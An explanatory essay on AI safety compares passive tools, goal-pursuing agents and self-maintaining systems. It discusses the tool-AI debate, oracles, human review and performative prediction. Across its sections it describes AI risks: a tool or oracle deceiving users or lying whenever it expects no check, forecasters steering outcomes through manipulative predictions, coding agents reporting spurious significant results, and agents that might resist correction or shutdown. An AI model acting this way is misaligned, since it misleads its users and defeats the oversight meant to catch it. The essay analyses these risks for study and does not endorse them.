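# The difference between a passive tool and a self-maintaining agent

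## What are a tool, an agent and a self-maintaining system?

In writing on AI safety, a tool is a system that computes an answer and reports it, leaving any action to its user. An agent chooses and carries out actions on its environment in pursuit of a goal. The contrast between the two became a topic in AI safety in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. A self-maintaining system helps to keep itself in existence through its own activity, as living cells do. In the best-known biological account of this, called autopoiesis, a cell is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts.

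Many researchers think the difference matters for catastrophic risk, because a capable system that pursues a goal might also protect itself against people trying to correct it or switch it off. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper, lists such self-protection among the dangers of AI agents and warns that the harm from badly designed or poorly supervised ones could be "even catastrophic".

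Acting on the environment, pursuing a goal and maintaining oneself are three different properties, and some ordinary systems have one without another. A single scale running from pocket calculators up to animals would mix them up.

### Four systems and a storm

A route planner takes a map, a starting point and a destination, searches for the fastest route, displays it and stops. The search has a goal of a sort, which is to minimise travel time, but the program does nothing to make the driver arrive. The displayed route is still correct if the driver parks and goes to lunch.

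A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off without anyone approving each switch. After someone opens a window, it brings the room back to the set temperature. So it acts and steers towards an outcome, but none of this keeps the thermostat itself in existence. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) calls this kind of regulation "extrinsic" and contrasts it with the "intrinsic" regulation of an organism controlling its own body temperature. The feedback can be the same in both cases, but the thermostat regulates a quantity outside itself, while the organism regulates one inside itself.

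A bacterium has all three properties. In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), a bacterium senses the direction in which a chemical grows more concentrated, swims that way, finds food and so stays alive. Someone set the thermostat's goal of 20 degrees, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat staying in existence as a goal intrinsic to the organism, one that no outside observer has to assign.

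A hurricane is the awkward case. Moist air rises from a warm sea and condenses in the cold upper atmosphere. The heat this releases lowers the pressure, and, as *Emergence Explained* describes it, that maintains the very pressure difference that drives the storm. By the definition above this is self-maintenance. It is also precarious in the way life is: *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) groups hurricanes with organisms as structures that a flow of energy sustains and that fall apart after enough disruption. But a hurricane does not sense where the warm water lies and head for it. The prevailing winds carry it over land, and it dies there. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the word "passive" for self-maintaining structures that appear whenever the surrounding conditions are right, and a hurricane fits the description. (A rock outlasts all of these systems, but it does nothing in order to last.)

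The last item is the language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. A scaffold is ordinary software that feeds the model observations, acts on its outputs and calls it again. The table has separate rows for the model with and without a scaffold.

| System | Acts on its environment | Pursues a goal | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No, the driver does | Only within its calculation | No |
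| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, its owner's | No |
| Language model, one query | No, it returns text | Disputed | No |
| Language model in a scaffold | Yes | Yes, usually its user's | Not by default: people supply the power and hardware |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, its own | Yes |
| Hurricane | It has effects but selects none of them | No | Yes, while the warm water lasts |

### From one query to a loop

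*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent for programming, queries a model. Software assembles a text, called the prompt, and converts it into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens from these, and the software converts them back into text. Codex's requests are stateless, so each one must include the conversation history. Much like the route planner, a model used this way only produces text, which a reader may or may not act on. Chai and Railton similarly write that a language model in itself "cannot act on its own".

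In the loop, the model can produce tool calls as well as ordinary messages. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a command and its inputs. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model outputs a tool call for the command that prints that file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again, so the next output can depend on what the file contains. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a plain message telling the user that the diagram is in place. By then a file on the user's machine has changed, and Bolin notes that such changes are often the agent's main output, more than the closing message.

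The model itself did not have to change for this to happen. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats a single query as a degenerate case of an agent, with one call and no external action. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) identifies the minimum additions as memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools to act with. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for what they assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs it, though in practice the two overlap.

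*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) shows how much steering a loop makes possible. The researchers gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for a compelling finding. A single valid test, fixed in advance, would come out "significant" about 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Unlike a model answering one query, the agents could run an analysis, look at the result and try another. The experiment shows that they used what they observed to choose the next step until they got the kind of result requested. It does not show that they had a goal of their own, since the researchers had asked for something compelling.

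Such systems are now common. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion in 2025. Official definitions now reflect this use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, adapt during multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. This definition covers the first two columns of the table but not the third.

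### Goal-directed control without access, and access without control

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes steering towards goals from interacting with the world, which are easy to confuse because commercial agents do both at once. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that a program can query. (AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for an AI system that only answers questions, whether or not it has goals of its own.) Wang begins with a stationary oracle, which draws its responses to each query *q* from a fixed probability distribution, so the thousandth call with *q* has the same odds of each response as the first.

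Wang calls an oracle "agentic" when it gains goal-directed control, access to an environment, or both. A system has control without access if, on receiving a query, it splits a goal into parts, generates questions for itself, checks partial results, revises its plan and eventually stops, all without interacting with anything outside itself. A routine that deletes whatever file a query names has access without control, because it changes the world without a plan. Wang's label is therefore broader than "agent" as defined at the start, which requires both.

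Access itself comes in two grades. A system with read-only access can inspect files, databases or web pages. Read-write access lets it change them as well. Wang models the environment as a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, with two rules connecting them:

*eₜ = f(eₜ₋₁, uₜ)* and *oₜ = g(eₜ)*

The first rule determines the next state *eₜ* from the previous state and the action *uₜ*. The second determines what the system can observe in that state. In a computer's file system, for example, the state includes the contents of all the files, an action might be a command to delete one of them, and an observation might be a listing of a folder.

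A system with write access can fail in a way that a system that only answers questions cannot. When a stationary oracle answers wrongly, usually one more query is needed, but a wrong action can make the goal unreachable, for instance by deleting the only copy of a file the task needs. Wang calls this goal loss and shows that when every path to a solution keeps carrying this risk, more queries do not guarantee the desired quality.

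Suppose that an agentic oracle consists of an ordinary program that calls a stationary oracle, and that someone has its full description. Wang also proves that an outside program with access to the same stationary oracle can then reproduce the agentic oracle's behaviour, with the same probabilities for every history of the environment. Wang assumes here that an action in a given state always has the same effect. The construction is more or less a formal version of a scaffold, in which the stationary oracle keeps no memory and does not act on the environment, while the program around it keeps the records and issues the commands. Wang concedes that the assumption of a full description is often unrealistic for commercial systems, which may depend on private tools and memory. Even so, the proof is a good reason not to infer that a system is a tool because its central component is one.

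### Where the line goes

Each yes or no in the table depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The system's environment is everything outside that boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it. A boundary around the language model alone encloses something close to a tool, while one that also includes the scaffold encloses an agent, even though the physical setup is the same.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes this further. It starts from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in light of that goal, and it argues that all four depend on the observer's commitments. Goals are the hardest to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set it to 20 degrees", and a rock can be described as having the goal of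 rolling down a hill. Ruling such cases out takes a further principle. The usual one, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to attribute a goal to a system only if doing so helps to explain or predict what the system does. Gravity already accounts for the rock's motion, so a goal adds nothing. The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves the formal proof to future work, but its point about goals seems right. The table is still not arbitrary, because its entries are settled once an observer has fixed the boundary and the standard for goals.

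A thermostat counts as an agent under some standards but not others. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, require an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to change its behaviour when that relationship changes. If an installer crosses the wires so that the signal for heat turns on the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep signalling for heat as the room gets colder. It therefore fails this test, though it still pursues a goal in the weaker sense that steering towards a temperature explains what it does. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish autonomy over means from autonomy over ends, and their test requires only autonomy over means. A driverless taxi, for example, chooses its own turns to reach an address the passenger chose.

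Chai and Railton describe agency by seven capacities, each a matter of degree, and don't look for a single threshold. The capacities are: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. They also count a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room as an agent. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, usually doesn't count, because it takes no actions beyond predicting. Self-maintenance is not among the seven capacities. Chai and Railton describe survival as a problem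 that the earliest living agents had to solve, which is a claim about how agency evolved and leaves open whether an artificial agent needs to maintain itself.

### Entropy and mutual information

Once we draw a line between a system and its environment, we can use information theory to measure, in bits, how strongly the two are related. For example, we can measure how closely a bacterium's internal state tracks the food around it, or how much a system's action affects what it senses later.

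Entropy is the measure of uncertainty. If *X* can take several values, each with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

*H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))*

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so its entropy is ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that entropy is low when the probability is concentrated on a few states and high when it is spread evenly. This is why entropy also appears in accounts of life. A living organism keeps itself within a narrow range of the physical states its matter could take, and that range widens after death.

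Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)*

Here *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the pair. Let *X* be the toss of the fair coin and *Y* the reading of a sensor that reports it. If the sensor is always right, only two combinations occur, each with probability ½. The pair then has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, so the reading removes all uncertainty about the toss. If the sensor reports at random, four combinations are equally likely, the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and the mutual information is 0. If the sensor is right nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. This is perhaps less than one would guess, because a reader of the sensor can't tell which reports are wrong.

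The same calculation applies if we replace the coin with food that is equally likely to lie to the left or to the right, and the sensor with a bacterium's internal chemistry. But mutual information measures only how much two things vary together, whether or not the connection makes any difference to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this purely statistical information "syntactic". A stone that has lain in the sun is warm, so its temperature carries information about the day's weather. The stone would last just as long without that information, while a bacterium whose chemistry no longer tracked the food would be more likely to starve.

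## Is an AI that only recommends safer than one that acts?

Karnofsky proposed the tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which explained why GiveWell did not recommend that charity. The Institute's researchers worked on the theory of "Friendly AI", hoping to give a future superhuman agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, such that maximising the number would be good for people. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody would have tested this one first. He thought tools were safer than any agent the Institute could hope to build.

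Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied later in 2012 that a tool this powerful would not be much easier to get right. Karnofsky still seems right that a tool's user who understands a plan can refuse a bad one, while an agent's user may never get the chance. But this advantage shrinks as plans become harder to understand.

### Report or execute

Karnofsky describes the tool and the agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate, from a data set *D*, which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions scored well.

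Google Maps scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and a driver who dislikes the top route can change the settings and look at another. Some programs can either act on their results or only report them. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it can also just display its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate a program's calculation from the step that follows, they can instruct the program to report the result instead of acting on it. He believed that this was true of nearly all modern software. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence involves scoring possible actions before acting.

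One objection is that a system may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is already an action. Karnofsky answers that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and why, and a person decides. Programmers could permit a few safe queries in advance, and could drop human approval for particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. (Each permission of this kind moves the system a little closer to being an agent.)

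Karnofsky also claims that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone. An agent that maximises *P* might mislead a person who stands in the way of a higher *P*. A tool is instructed to calculate and summarise, not to make *P* high in the real world. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary error rather than deception.

### The program line by line

Karnofsky had sketched such a program a year earlier, in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. The emails appear in Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Karnofsky called the imagined system "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across intellectual tasks in general. Here is each line of the program, with a driver's request as the example:

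1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For the driver, an earlier arrival might score higher.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through a fixed list of actions, which here are the possible routes.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts the outcome of one action from the fixed data. The route through town would take 35 minutes.
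4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` gives that outcome a score.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best so far. When the loop reaches a motorway route that takes 28 minutes, this route replaces the one through town as the leader.
6. `report($leading_action)` runs after the loop has finished. It breaks the leading action into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions.

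A programmer could turn this into an agent just by replacing `report` with a command that executes the action. Both versions search for the highest score in the same way. Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware.

That line also worried Tallinn. A system facing a very hard question might try to obtain more computing power to answer it, and calling the process a "function" does not rule this out. Karnofsky replied that a computer can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, as people do. This is a good answer for the program as written, because a calculation on fixed inputs contains no command to acquire hardware. But it is little help in judging whether anyone could write a general predictor that stayed within those limits.

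Tallinn also pointed out that someone could connect the tool to a "master" program, a short loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. In his example, the loop queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Today's scaffolds are master programs too, though with better purposes. Karnofsky conceded that converting the tool this way would probably be easy. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway loop. So his claim that the tool is safe applies only when its user has good intentions.

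### Yudkowsky's four unexplained components

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the program uses simple names for four things that nobody knew how to build. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they work.

An AI that only recommends actions must convert a short request into a rule that scores every outcome as the user would. It must then predict the consequences of actions in any field, from medicine to politics.

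A program that searches for plans cannot check every possible one, because there are far too many. If a plan has 30 steps with ten options at each, there are 10³⁰ versions of it, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years. Yudkowsky gives the example of A*, a standard route-planning method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first, instead of checking them all. Some faster variants guarantee only that the route's length is within a known factor of the shortest. The resulting plan therefore depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on what the user wanted.

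He also doubts that a faster copy of human prediction would be enough. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to invent new algorithms to do it. A tool that could improve on such results would need to do original research and write its own code, which is much more than looking up routes.

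The last component is the explanation to the user. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody could have confirmed even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. AlphaFold can now help check the predicted shape, but only a trial would show whether the protein cures cancer.

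Yudkowsky argues that a tool could still give harmful advice if it scored plans partly on how well the user understands them. In his example, taken from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that there is no way, that the patient will certainly die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes it and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the forecast proves correct because it helped cause the death. A tool that scores the accuracy of what it tells the patient could select this answer. If it instead scores how good the outcome is for the patient, it might select a falsehood that leads to a good outcome. If it scores happiness, it might recommend drugs that make the patient happy.

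Much of this shows that a tool is hard to build, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent. An agent needs the same understanding of the user's wishes, the same world model and the same search. If the programmers get the user's wishes wrong, an agent carries out the wrong plan, while a tool only displays it. The difficulty of getting those wishes right is therefore a reason to prefer the tool, as long as the user can spot the mistake.

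If the two designs share most of their components, a team building the tool would need mostly the same specialists, which weakens Karnofsky's claim that a tool would make the Institute's research irrelevant. Yudkowsky also gives good counterexamples to the claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without waiting for a person to approve each action.

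Yudkowsky's strongest argument against the safety claim is that a tool, unlike an agent, must explain its plans to be useful. If the user cannot check a plan, the tool does not provide the protection it was supposed to. And a program that chooses its words by their effect on the user has something close to a reason to deceive. Even so, he wrote in a comment under Karnofsky's essay that he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential". His point was that getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent.

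### When a tool would have a reason to deceive

The dispute about deception depends on an ambiguity in `prediction_function`. The function might predict what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if the program displayed the plan to them.

Suppose plan A is worth 100 if people carry it out, but they would accept it only 10% of the time. Plan B is worth 60, and they would accept it 90% of the time. A plan they refuse is worth 0. A program that scores each plan as if people will carry it out ranks A first, by 100 to 60. A program that scores the predicted effect of displaying each plan ranks B first, by 54 (0.9 × 60) to 10 (0.1 × 100). A misleading description that raised the acceptance of A to 90% would raise A's score from 10 to 90 in the second program but leave it at 100 in the first.

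Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a similar point in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (Grace, 2014). She considers a tool whose user wants paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal. If the tool searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips, its top-ranked plan can sound so bad that nobody would follow it. If it searches for words to say that would lead to many paperclips, it will favour persuasive ones. The user might still overlook a perverse way of fulfilling the request in the first case, but the plan was not selected for hiding it.

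Karnofsky's program chooses the action before it calls `report`, so it searches for a plan. His claim about deception therefore holds if the program assumes that people carry out each plan, and if `report` follows a fixed format instead of searching for effective words. But a program that assumes people carry out each plan may recommend a diet that works perfectly for anyone who sticks to it, even if almost nobody does.

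Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent. A harmful plan would be a long list of emails, research grants and computer commands, without the label "kill all humans". The user would therefore depend on a summary, and somebody has to specify what makes a summary good. If the standard is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, the tool's top-ranked plan might include rewiring their minds so that they agree. Comparing summaries doesn't solve the problem, because people don't know what is in the plans being summarized.

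Armstrong also imagines a plan to kill named people one after another. The users would become suspicious after a couple of deaths and stop, so the plan would score badly. He infers that a tool would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. But this follows only if the tool takes the users' likely reactions into account. His worry about summaries is harder to answer, because even an honest summary in a fixed format can leave out a crucial detail.

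### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Karnofsky insisted that his tool was different from the "oracle AI" researchers had already discussed. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) wrote the main paper on oracles, and they thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky read them as assuming that an oracle is an agent in a box, with its own utility function, which people isolate from the world and allow only to answer questions. His tool would have no motives, so there would be nothing to restrain. In the emails with Tallinn he had called it "a form of Oracle", which is also right if an oracle is any AI that only answers questions.

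Bostrom later sorted possible superintelligent systems into four types, and asked which safety precautions would work for each.

| Type | What it does | Does its design include goals? | Can people box it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculates and reports | No | Perhaps |
| Oracle | Answers questions | Usually, such as the goal of answering truthfully | Yes |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Yes | Only with difficulty |
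| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands | Yes | No |

The types differ less in what people could achieve with them than in the precautions they allow. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for what a genie would have done, or write the source code for a genie. But an oracle allows precautions that the others don't. Bostrom suggests giving it the goal of answering a single question and then resetting it, so that it has no incentive to steer its users towards easier questions later. He sees little point in a physically confined genie, because people could ask an oracle for a blueprint, inspect it and build it themselves. Being able to command a genie to stop may not make it safer than a sovereign, because the genie will ignore the new command if carrying out the earlier one has become its final goal.

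Bostrom doubts that ordinary software is a good model for a safe superintelligence. Ordinary programs often do things their programmers did not intend, and people survive these failures because the programs have limited capabilities. This is a strong reply to Karnofsky's appeal to the safety record of existing software, since Google Maps may be harmless mainly because it can do so little. But Bostrom's argument doesn't show that reporting a plan is as risky as executing it.

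The risk of misuse makes it harder to rank these systems by safety. An oracle, a genie or a tool would give its operator immense power. A sovereign is the hardest type to control, but Bostrom notes that people could design one to give no person or group special influence over the outcome.

### What a human reviewer adds

Review is most useful when the reviewer can follow the plan. In Armstrong's example, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first. A person reading a tool's list would reject that plan and see that the system had misunderstood the request, so the programmers could correct it before the next attempt. Karnofsky thought the Institute's approach lacked this feedback.

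The reviewer only needs to be able to check the answer, not find it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, Bostrom observes that a simple mechanical procedure can check a mathematical proof that took great insight to find. He suggests asking even an untrustworthy oracle to identify a flaw in a proposed AI design and explain it in twenty words or less. A designer who had missed the flaw might be able to confirm it. But if the oracle reports no flaw, the designer has learned very little.

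When checking every answer is impractical, Bostrom proposes checking a random sample. If 5% of all answers are wrong, the probability that 59 randomly chosen ones are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 correct answers are fairly good evidence that fewer than one in 20 is wrong. But the sample can include only answers that people are able to check. A deceptive oracle could answer truthfully whenever it expected that someone could check and lie the rest of the time, so even a perfect sample would be no evidence about the other answers.

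Bostrom suggests a safeguard for answers that nobody can check: build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and show people an answer only when all of them agree. Oracles that cannot communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie, because there are many possible false answers. This helps somewhat against deception but less against honest mistakes, since systems that learned from similar data may well be wrong in the same way.

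A plan that the reviewer cannot follow is a harder case. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) considers a system that tries to do what its user wants and previews the results of a plan, but is slightly wrong about the user's values. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the system has to choose which details to mention, and it can point out a troubling one only if it already suspects that the user might object. If it does not know where it is wrong about the user's values, the preview may leave out the detail that would have made the user refuse, and the user's approval then adds little beyond a delay.

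The delay can still be useful if people use it to run tests. Doctors who could not follow the reasoning behind the cancer protein could try it on cells, then on animals and then on a few volunteers, and stop if something went wrong. Testing works for plans whose harms show up early and are reversible. Some agents also allow for a delay. Bostrom describes a genie that predicts the outcome of a command and asks for confirmation before proceeding. With a tool, the delay is automatic because nothing happens until a person acts.

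Human review also slows a system down. Grace notes that a daily check might add little delay, while requiring a person to understand every decision would add a lot. Reviewers under pressure to keep up may start approving plans they have not read, and a tool used this way is not much safer than an agent.

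## Can a system that only answers questions still change the world?

A reviewer can refuse a plan before anything happens, but a forecast leaves less room for this because people may react as soon as they read it. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a central bank that predicts a recession. Businesses then build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. Even an owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies has a reason to hold back, because other owners will probably believe the forecast. Yudkowsky's patient, who dies because of a fatal prognosis, is a smaller example of a self-fulfilling forecast.

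### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Suppose an AI system announces the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the number is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 5%. If the number is 50% or higher, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 99%. The system can therefore announce either 5% or 99%, and either number will be accurate once people have heard it.

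A common way to grade such forecasts is by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the error is the squared difference between the outcome and the announced probability. On average, the two accurate forecasts score:

- Announcing 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- Announcing 99%: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The forecast that ruins the bank has about a fifth of the other forecast's error, because an almost certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A developer who tried many forecasters on banks like this and kept the most accurate would end up with one that announces failures.

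The pressure is towards predictable outcomes, which is sometimes harmless. If the bank failed only 0.1% of the time when depositors stayed, the calm forecast would have the lower error, at about 0.001. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a predictor that favoured highly stable futures would be unsafe, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would presumably reject a forecast that looked catastrophic, so the pressure would favour predictable futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast. The argument concerns very capable systems, and no experiment has shown a predictor doing anything so drastic.

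### Side effects, training and goals

A system's answers sometimes change the world only as a side effect. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. The service gains nothing from this, since its prediction turns out wrong. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a lender estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Yet the model behind the estimate may have been trained only on old records, without taking this effect into account.

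Training can also favour influence, as when a developer selects the bank's forecaster for accuracy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a very simple test of this, in which a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

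Ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions after each round's error, almost never led the program to exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the manipulative prediction, even though they were still scored on accuracy. Adding population-based training to a simulated news recommender also made users' interests drift faster and further.

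Finally, a system might seek influence as a goal. It would work out that announcing 99% causes a run on the bank, and announce 99% for that reason. The programs in Krueger and colleagues' test can't have done this, because each predictor consisted of just two adjustable numbers. A system that aims to make banks predictable might also look for other ways to do so, while a predictor that training has merely nudged towards 99% may not. We can't tell from a single announcement of 99% which kind of system produced it.

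### Forecasts that stay true once announced

Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the thing it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let *R(p)* be the outcome that follows when someone announces *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast stays true if

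*R(p) = p*

Such a forecast is called a fixed point. If *R* is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps, there must be at least one. The graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

If *R* does jump, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified Covid-19 forecast. If the announced probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, the authorities impose social distancing and there is no outbreak. If it is 50% or lower, they do nothing and there is one, so every possible forecast is wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by predicting the outcome of each response separately, with many cases if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both predictions stay true whatever the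 authorities decide, provided that the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision.

However, conditional forecasts bring back the problem of incentives. Only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, so a forecaster can gain by steering people towards whichever option is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two predictors compete, so that being more accurate raises one's score and lowers the other's. If both are equally accurate about every option, neither gains from steering the choice. The method worked in a toy experiment.

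A fixed point also need not be the forecast with the best score. Suppose a bank's risk of failure is always 20% plus half of the announced forecast. The only accurate announcement is 40%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. But the best-scoring announcement is 0%, which has an expected squared error of only 0.20 even though it understates the resulting risk by 20 percentage points.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (The first bank is an exception because small changes in the forecast make no difference except at 50%.) With only two possible outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily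 small, but it must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

One alternative is to train on the results of the previous forecast, announce a new one and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a newspaper's AI whose forecasts of a bank run have fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If it first announces 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%, so it announces that next, and the forecasts fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 90%. The starting point determines which fixed point the AI reaches, because each forecast is the best fit to the latest data and ignores its own effect. This removes the pressure to pick the most predictable future, but it doesn't ensure a good one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this kind of retraining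 may never settle on a forecast when forecasts strongly influence outcomes.

### Grading only the answers nobody reads

The bank's forecaster has an incentive to announce failure because its score depends on what depositors do after hearing the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to break this connection. Usually the system produces an answer and shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. The reward is

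*R = I × S(F, o)*

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the system's answer and *S* is a score for accuracy. Since only unread answers can earn anything, the best answer is a prediction of what happens when nobody reads it. If depositors who hear nothing leave their money in the bank, that answer is 5%. Announcing 99% would now have an expected squared error of 0.93, because no depositor would hear the announcement.

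A counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction, works well for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, the oracle would forecast how a Covid outbreak would unfold without the forecast. This would be useful because the authorities would then act, and the outbreak would not unfold as predicted.

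On other questions, people's reaction to an answer can make it wrong in a less helpful way. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on the answers people read, and more training of the same kind would not have helped. For this company, a forecast of 10.5 would have stayed correct after people read it, but nothing in the design steers the network towards that number.

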